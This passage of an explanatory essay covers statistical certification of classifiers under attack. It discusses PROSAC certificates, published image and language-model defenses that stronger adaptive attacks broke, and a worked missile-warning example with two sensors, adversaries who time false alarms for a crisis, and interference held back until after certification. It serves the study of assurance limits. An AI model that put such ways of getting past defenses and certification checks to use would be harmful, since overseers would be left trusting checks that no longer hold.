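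Trying every combination of settings takes a long time, so Feng and colleagues use a search procedure to estimate the largest p-value. The tester then has to use a threshold stricter than ζ to preserve the guarantee. The threshold depends partly on how smoothly the p-value changes between settings, and the tester has to assume that smoothness.

A PROSAC certificate covers one attack program with a fixed budget, a fixed measure of change and a finite list of settings. Feng and colleagues explain that they had to fix the budget because nobody could limit the risk from an attacker who may change a picture by any amount.

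### A true certificate and an unlisted attack

Suppose that a company wants a certificate for a classifier that recognizes road signs. Its testers allow an attack to change each pixel by at most 3 percent of the brightness range. They know of three attack programs, A, B and C, and treat them as three settings on one list, which the reasoning about the largest p-value permits. Two other attacks exist that the testers have never heard of. All the figures are invented:

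| Attack | On the testers' list | Within the pixel limit | Successes on 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 12 |
| B | yes | yes | 31 |
| C | yes | yes | 64 |
| D | no | yes | 430 |
| E | no | no | 950 |

C is the most successful attack on the list. Its p-value is about one in 10,000, far below 0.05, so the testers certify that the risk from the listed attacks is below 10 percent. The certificate is correct and remains so after somebody discovers D and E, because it covers only A, B and C.

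Testing more pictures would not help. With a million pictures, the testers would know C's success rate very precisely but still know nothing about D's. Because they draw the pictures at random from a population, statistics can limit the effect of an unlucky draw, and ζ is that limit. No similar calculation can limit the effect of missing an attack, because the testers include only the attacks they happen to know.

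The company can fairly say that it never promised protection against E, which breaks the pixel limit. D is more embarrassing because it obeys every rule in the company's own threat model. Even if A, B and C had never succeeded, a 20 percent chance that the adversary has D would alone put the probability of failure in an attack at 0.2 × 0.43, or 8.6 percent.

### Defenses that failed against stronger attacks

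Researchers have repeatedly been in the company's position. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defenses for image classifiers from papers accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed that the defenses worked even against an attacker with full access to the classifier, but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine appeared strong because they kept the usual attack programs from finding adversarial inputs that still existed.

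Athalye and colleagues used stronger attacks to defeat six of those seven completely and the other partly. They stayed within the threat model each paper stated, so their attacks resembled D, not E. Under these attacks, the classifier's accuracy was 0 percent with four of the defenses, each used alone; 5 and 9 percent with two others; and 55 percent with the partly defeated one.

One defense, which trains the classifier on adversarial inputs, performed as claimed. That classifier still labeled 47 percent of the attacked pictures correctly.

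Two of the nine defenses therefore survived. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a developer's record, extended to records that include failures, would give a tenth defense of this kind a (2 + 1)/(9 + 2) chance of surviving, or about 27 percent. This figure is rough because all nine came from one conference and testing has improved since then, but it is a better guide to the chance of an attack like D than the defenders' own results, which looked good for all nine.

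Athalye and colleagues also published a list of signs that a test is too weak, and warned that it might be incomplete. For example, an attack that may change a picture without limit should always succeed, and if it does not, the attack program is at fault. Other researchers began to treat a defense that showed none of the signs as robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not describe every case of false robustness, so it cannot show that a defense is robust.

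Defenses kept failing after 2018. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break published image defenses, and cite two papers from 2020 as part of their evidence. They also bypassed 12 recent defenses for language models, with success rates above 90 percent against most, although the original evaluations had found rates near zero for the majority.

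### What a conditional certificate is good for

Supporters of these methods can accept this whole record and still defend a certificate that covers only listed attacks. Unlike a failure rate, a proof shows that no input in a defined set causes a failure. Dong and colleagues argue that requiring a system to have no adversarial inputs is neither necessary nor realistic. Every practical application accepts some risk, and a developer who knows that adversarial inputs exist still needs to know how common they are.

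Developers can also use these numbers to choose between designs. Training on adversarial inputs lowered Dong and colleagues' estimate of p for the digits, the photographs and the underwater vehicle. For the wheeled robot, it reduced a standard sign-recognition score from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a large loss may make a system less reliable overall. A developer who measured only resistance to small changes could therefore choose a version that is less reliable overall.

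Rankings are less reliable when an adversary is involved, because the classifier that does better against the listed attacks may do worse against an attack nobody has tried. A buyer can still use the ranking as a reason to prefer one design if both faced the same list and the attackers had adapted their programs to each.

A bad result is more dependable than a good one, because if a listed attack succeeds on 430 of 1,000 pictures, the classifier is vulnerable whatever other attacks exist. A narrow failure is weaker evidence, because PROSAC limits the chance of certifying an unsafe classifier but not the chance of rejecting a safe one. A classifier with a true adversarial risk of 9 percent is safe by the experiment's standard, but it would fail a 1,000-picture test about 85 percent of the time. Feng and colleagues think too much caution is not necessarily bad in a first step toward certification.

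They also hope that the method will help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires some systems to be resilient to attack. An inspector could at least see which attack, budget and settings the company had used. A critic can object that the list of attacks is too short or the budget too small, just as critics can with the threat that a reactor's guards must defeat, and the tester can run the test again. Critics can challenge Dong and colleagues' assumptions in the same way, and testers using that method can replace a weak estimate of Qᵢ or pᵢ with a better one.

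Who writes the list therefore matters a great deal. The researchers who designed the nine defenses of 2018 reported reassuring results, but people trying to break those defenses found the attacks that succeeded. A government that asks for such a certificate would do better to have the list written by people who gain nothing if the classifier passes.

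## A missile-warning classifier worked through with numbers

A government that buys a warning classifier will want to know how often to expect a false alarm from any cause, including a hostile one. Suppose a classifier receives 100 benign events a day, such as forest fires, space launches and sunlight on cloud, and the government will accept an average of one false attack verdict in 100 years. The figures in this example are invented unless they come from a named source or an earlier case.

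### One false alarm in a century

A century contains about 3.65 million of these events, so the probability p that the classifier labels the next benign event an attack must be below 1 in 3.65 million. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 11 million events without a false verdict. The network would need 300 years to record that many. A network with 1,000 events a day would also need 300 years, because p would have to be ten times lower and the test would require ten times as many events.

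The 11 million events also have to be independent. If one forest fire causes 50 detections in an afternoon and the classifier labels the first correctly, it will probably get the other 49 right too, so testers should count the 50 detections as roughly one event. If every event came in such a group, 300 years of records would provide about as much evidence as six years of independent events.

Suppose that the testers overcome all this, perhaps with a very good simulator, and that p is exactly at the limit. The classifier then produces an average of 0.01 random false alarms a year. It has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one in a century, because the requirement limits only the average rate.

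### Adding an adversary

Let a be the probability that somebody tries to cause a false attack verdict in a given year, and s the probability that such an attempt succeeds. With N benign events a year, the yearly risk of a false alarm is about

N × p + a × s

If a is 0.02 and s is 0.5, the risk is 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.02. Improving the classifier until p is ten times lower reduces the risk by less than half, to 0.001 + 0.01, or 0.011. The government would need 110 million test events to confirm that improvement in the classifier.

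Both p and s depend on the same failure set F, here the benign or faked events that the classifier labels as attacks. The difference is in how the events arrive. If A(x) is the probability that an attempt presents the classifier with event x, then

s = Σ A(x), for all x in F

A low p does not limit this sum, so s could be almost anything between 0 and 1. An analyst who used p in place of s would expect one successful deception in 183 million years. If s is 0.5, the true figure is one in 100 years, so the analyst has understated the chance of success per attempt by a factor of about 1.8 million.

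The work that lowers p may lower s too. If it also halved s, the yearly risk would fall to 0.006. But the only way to find out whether s fell is to attack the improved classifier, because a new estimate of p would be the same either way.

Random failure can still be the larger problem:

| a | s | Hostile false alarms a year | Total | Total if p is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.01001 | 0.00101 |
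| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.0105 | 0.0015 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0102 | 0.0012 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.101 |

The two terms are equal when a × s is 0.01. If s were 6 percent, the rate at which the KataGo attack beat Leela Zero, attackers would have to try about once every six years for the hostile term to match the random one. Anyone who expects one attempt in a thousand years should attribute more than 90 percent of the risk to random failure, whatever the value of s, and so has good reason to test the benign failure rate.

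The formula leaves out false data that enters the system after the classifier, as in the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. If an adversary could insert such data, the formula would need another term, which no test of the classifier can reduce.

### Forty years without an attempt

Suppose the government knows of no attempt in the past 40 years. The probability of such a record is (1 − a)⁴⁰, which falls to 5 percent when a is about 0.07. The government can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that a is below about 7 percent a year. Barrett and colleagues apply the same formula to 37 years without an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia and get an upper limit of 8 percent a year. They use this limit only to check their model, and expect many readers to find it too high to be of much use.

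Below that limit, the record is only weak evidence for one value of a over another. The probability of forty quiet years is 96 percent if a is 0.001 and 45 percent if a is 0.02. An analyst who had considered the two values equally likely would now favor the lower one by about two to one, although they differ by a factor of 20.

Years without an attempt provide no information about s. With no cases, the rule that Barrett and colleagues used for launch decisions gives an average of one in two. This example uses that value for s to represent ignorance. If failed attempts can go unnoticed, the government knows even less, since its record then limits only the product a × s. A state that tried every year for 40 years, with a 5 percent chance of success each time, would have a 13 percent chance of failing every time.

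Most of those years would also belong to older software and sensors. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence a failure-free record provides when conditions change. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a few beliefs that an assessor can defend and finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), researchers have done preliminary work on applying the method to classifiers that choose between two labels.

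*Reusing Operational Evidence* uses the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. An assessor is 80 percent sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most one driving scenario in 10,000. She is also 90 percent sure that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, she can be at least 84.4 percent confident that the summer failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the previous winter raises this to 89.9 percent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter driving helps less and less.

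The quiet years count even this much only if the assessor believes the new conditions are no worse. She could hardly believe that about a deliberate attack, in which somebody selects events because the warning classifier gets them wrong. Without that belief, the quiet years add little or nothing to her confidence about s.

### Two sensors and one deception

A government might try to avoid the 300-year test by using two classifiers, one for infrared and one for radar, and reporting an attack only if both detect one. Suppose each mislabels one benign event in 2,000 as an attack. If they fail independently, both fail on one event in four million, which meets the requirement. Testers could check each classifier on 6,000 events, which is two months of operation.

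Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, analyze this kind of claim for pairs of programs that watch a computer network for intruders. They say that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct". Let θA(x) and θB(x) be the probabilities that classifiers A and B mislabel event x, and let pA and pB be the averages of these over ordinary use. If the two fail independently on any one given event, then over all events

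P(both fail) = Σ Q(x) × θA(x) × θB(x) = pA × pB + cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the events that are hard for one classifier tend to be hard for the other. Suppose one benign event in 10,000 is a rocket on an unusual path, and each classifier mislabels such rockets half the time. Each can still have an overall failure rate of 1 in 2,000. But they fail together on about one event in 40,000, so the network raises a false alarm roughly once a year. A test of 6,000 events has a 55 percent chance of including no such rocket.

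Events that fool both classifiers stay rare in ordinary use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that attackers control the mix of attacks, so an adversary who finds one such event can use it every time. The covariance measured in ordinary use is then irrelevant to how often both classifiers fail.

Infrared and radar are still a better pair than two copies of the same sensor, because a deception has to produce both heat and a matching echo. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the adversary has a single deception that fools both. If he does not, he has to fool each separately, with an independent 10 percent chance of success against each. His chance of fooling both is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10, or about 6 percent, mostly from the single deception. Against one sensor he would succeed 14.5 percent of the time, so the second sensor helps, but much less than it would if the chances of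 fooling each sensor were fully independent.

Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about the internet's 13 root servers, which help direct traffic. An attacker who must guess a separate password for each server needs about 13 times the effort of breaking into one, but an attacker who finds a flaw shared by all 13 needs hardly more effort than for a single server. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) finds that analysts who assume flaws are independent overestimate how many different attacks an adversary must obtain.

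US Strategic Command compares results from different types of sensors to judge how serious a possible launch is, according to the Nautilus Institute's analysis of a command instruction on missile warning. Software that merges the sensors' data before anyone compares them could weaken that check, because an error in the merging would affect every later step. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* describes software that would combine many sources in one program and pass its results directly to other machines. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes a similar risk in China, where interest in merging sensor data and optimism about AI's ability to recognize false alarms may undermine any two-sensor rule. Officers can keep the benefit of two sensors if they still see each one's result separately.

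### The moment of a false alarm

Every false alarm counts equally toward the yearly risk of 0.02, but some are much more likely to start a war. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, modeled the reliability of the American warning and command network because the choice of response policy depends partly on how reliable the network's information is. Barrett and colleagues add that leaders may be more willing to launch in a crisis.

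Suppose leaders would launch after one false alarm in 10,000 in ordinary times and one in ten during a crisis. By the earlier estimate from the same model, only about one accidental alarm in 640 would occur during a crisis. Overall, about one accidental alarm in 3,900 would therefore lead to a launch. If an adversary waits for a crisis to cause a false alarm, the chance of a launch is one in ten, about 390 times as high.

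| Source | False alarms a year | Chance of a launch after each | Mistaken launches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random failure | 0.01 | 0.00026 | 0.0000026 |
| Adversary who waits for a crisis | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The two sources cause the same number of false alarms, but the adversary accounts for more than 99 percent of the mistaken launches. Reducing p by a factor of ten would prevent about one mistaken launch in 400.

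This comparison assumes too many attempts by the adversary, because he can make one only when a crisis occurs. The model has a crisis about once in 37 years, so setting a to 0.02 assumes that he acts in three out of four crises. If he acts in only one out of ten, his false alarms still cause about 50 times as many launches as random ones do. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their model may leave out important aspects of how intelligent terrorists behave, and that terrorists might deliberately time an attack for a crisis.

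An adversary with continuing access to the software can also behave normally until the software is certified, and only then interfere. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that, if the certificate is visible to the adversary, final, and allows H further uses without inspection, this strategy can cause on average at least H × (v − p) × (1 − γ) extra failures. Here v and p are the failure probabilities per use with and without interference, and 1 − γ is the lowest permitted chance that an untouched system passes.

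### Missed attacks

The government can at least record what its sensors detect on ordinary days to estimate how often the classifier will raise a false alarm, since sources of false alarms such as forest fires do not depend on how the classifier works. Estimating how often it will miss an attack is harder because every input that matters comes from an enemy. The probability of failure on demand depends on the operational profile, meaning how likely each kind of attack is, and no natural process sets those likelihoods because the enemy chooses the missiles, the launch sites and the time.

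Testers therefore have to decide how many attacks of each kind to simulate. Suppose there are three kinds, and the system reports an attack if either the infrared or the radar classifier does. The system misses an attack only if both classifiers do, which cannot happen more often than the better of the two misses it:

| Kind of attack | Planners' guess at its share | Infrared misses | Radar misses | Both miss, at most |
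|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 0.5% | 4% | 0.5% |
| C | 1% | 20% | 3% | 3% |

With the planners' guesses as weights, the system misses at most 0.17 percent of attacks. If the planners changed their guesses to 50, 30 and 20 percent, the limit would rise to 0.8 percent with no change to the software. An enemy who knows the table will choose C, for which the limit is 3 percent. Only the 3 percent limit does not depend on a guess about the enemy's preferences.

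Littlewood and Strigini give the weighted version of this limit and advise measuring intrusion detectors separately for each category of attack. For warning software, testers could run 3,000 simulated attacks of each listed kind, or 120,000 for 40 kinds. If the system misses none, the government can say with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 for every listed kind. Running 40 tests doesn't lower that confidence, for the same reason as with the list of attacks on image classifiers.

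An enemy's choice is not entirely free. He has to use missiles he has already built, and he may choose targets and launch sites for reasons unrelated to the classifier. An intelligence service that obtained his war plan could draw up a realistic profile from it. That profile would be better than a guess, but it would become obsolete if he found a weakness in the classifier and changed the plan. There would also be no series of attacks to check it against.

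The choice of rule for combining the sensors creates another difficulty. A government worried about faked attacks will want both classifiers to agree before the system reports one, but an enemy who wants to hide real missiles then has to fool only one of them. Suppose an adversary can fool any one sensor 10 percent of the time, for either purpose, and that his successes are independent:

| Rule for reporting an attack | Faked attack succeeds | Real attack stays hidden |
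|---|---|---|
| Both of two sensors | 1% | 19% |
| Either of two sensors | 19% | 1% |
| At least two of three sensors | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, study a motor controller that applies the two-of-three rule to three communication channels. The rule makes it harder to send the motor a false command, because an attacker has to break the encryption on two channels. But he can read the motor's data by breaking the encryption on any one of them, so adding channels makes spying easier. Under the same rule, a third kind of sensor would give a warning network a reasonable compromise between false alarms and missed attacks, provided that no single deception works on two of the three.

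### Opinion, deterrence, secrecy and access

Despite all these difficulties, one can still put numbers on a and s to express the owner's uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini defend this use of probability, but they concede that statistical extrapolation is "close to impossible" for one-off attacks by hostile governments. That leaves expert judgment, and they think its main benefit is that other people can inspect and criticize it.

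That benefit is real, because a decision may not need precise values. Suppose the government can pay either to make p ten times lower or to halve s. Lowering p prevents 0.009 false alarms a year, and halving s prevents half of a × s. If the aim is fewer false alarms, halving s is better only when a × s is above 0.018, so at the example's values the government should pay to lower p. If the aim is fewer mistaken launches and the adversary waits for a crisis, halving s is better whenever a × s is above about 1 in 22,000. Officials who disagree about a by a factor of 100 could still agree to pay for halving s.

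Deterrence lowers a. A state that faked a missile attack on a nuclear power would risk retaliation if caught, which is a strong reason to think few states would try. If deterrence reduced a from 0.02 to 0.002, the yearly risk would fall to 0.011, the same as with a tenfold improvement in p. Deterrence works less well on a terrorist group that wants two countries to destroy each other, or on a state that expects a third country to get the blame. Falcone and colleagues argue that their delayed-launch policy would also make a combined cyber and missile attack less attractive, because the attacker would expect retaliation even if the cyberattack confused the president.

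But an estimate of a is valid only for a particular s. A state that finds a method with a 95 percent chance of success is more likely to use it than a state whose best method has a 50 percent chance. Gashi and colleagues note that raising the effort an attack requires may persuade an attacker to give up or choose another target. They leave predicting when he will strike to intelligence work and calculate only his chance of success if he tries. A warning office could divide the work the same way, as long as the intelligence analysts know what the testers have found.

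Keeping the classifier secret lowers s. Gashi and colleagues reject secrecy for their motor controller, because an attacker could read the manufacturer's documentation or buy a controller to study. A warning classifier is not on sale, so secrecy protects it better. Suppose s is 0.06 while the software stays secret and 0.5 once a state has stolen it. If the chance of theft is 2 percent a year, it reaches 45 percent over 30 years of service, and the average s rises to about 0.26. If the theft went unnoticed, the owner would still be relying on 0.06. Gashi and colleagues also warn that long-lived equipment gives a patient attacker years to work on what he has collected.

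The most persuasive reply, at least for faked attacks, is that few people can show the sensors a convincing false event. An adversary might need a rocket and a launch site, and each attempt would be expensive and visible, which limits who can try and how often they can practice. This reply is weaker if the adversary can reach the system another way, such as through malicious code hidden in components before the military installs them, which Falcone and colleagues mention. It also doesn't help with missed attacks, because an enemy who launches a real attack already has the missiles.

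### Claims that a government could still make

The government can still make several claims about this classifier, if it names the conditions and has the right evidence for each:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| On benign events, the false-alarm rate is below 2.7 in ten million | 11 million independent events without a false verdict, from recordings or a simulator that reproduces rare natural events in the right proportions |
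| For every listed kind of attack, the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 simulated attacks of each kind without a miss, and reasons to trust the intelligence behind the simulations |
| The system withstands a defined adversary | Repeated attacks by independent testers with at least that adversary's knowledge, equipment and time |
| Design 1 is harder to fool than design 2 | The same testers attacking both, adapting their methods to each |
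| Hostile false alarms are rarer than one in 100 years | Expert opinions about a and s, with their ranges and the reasons for them |

The benign rate is the only claim in the table that could rest largely on recorded events. The miss rates hold only under stated conditions, like a certificate for an image classifier, and the claim about a defined adversary resembles the rule for reactor guards. Testers who fail to fool the classifier might have succeeded with another month of work, so the government should report how long they tried.

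If the developers retrain the classifier, its failure set changes. The old version's failure-free record supports the new version only if the government has good reason to believe the new one is no worse. An adversary may also have found a weakness in the new version that the old one did not have.
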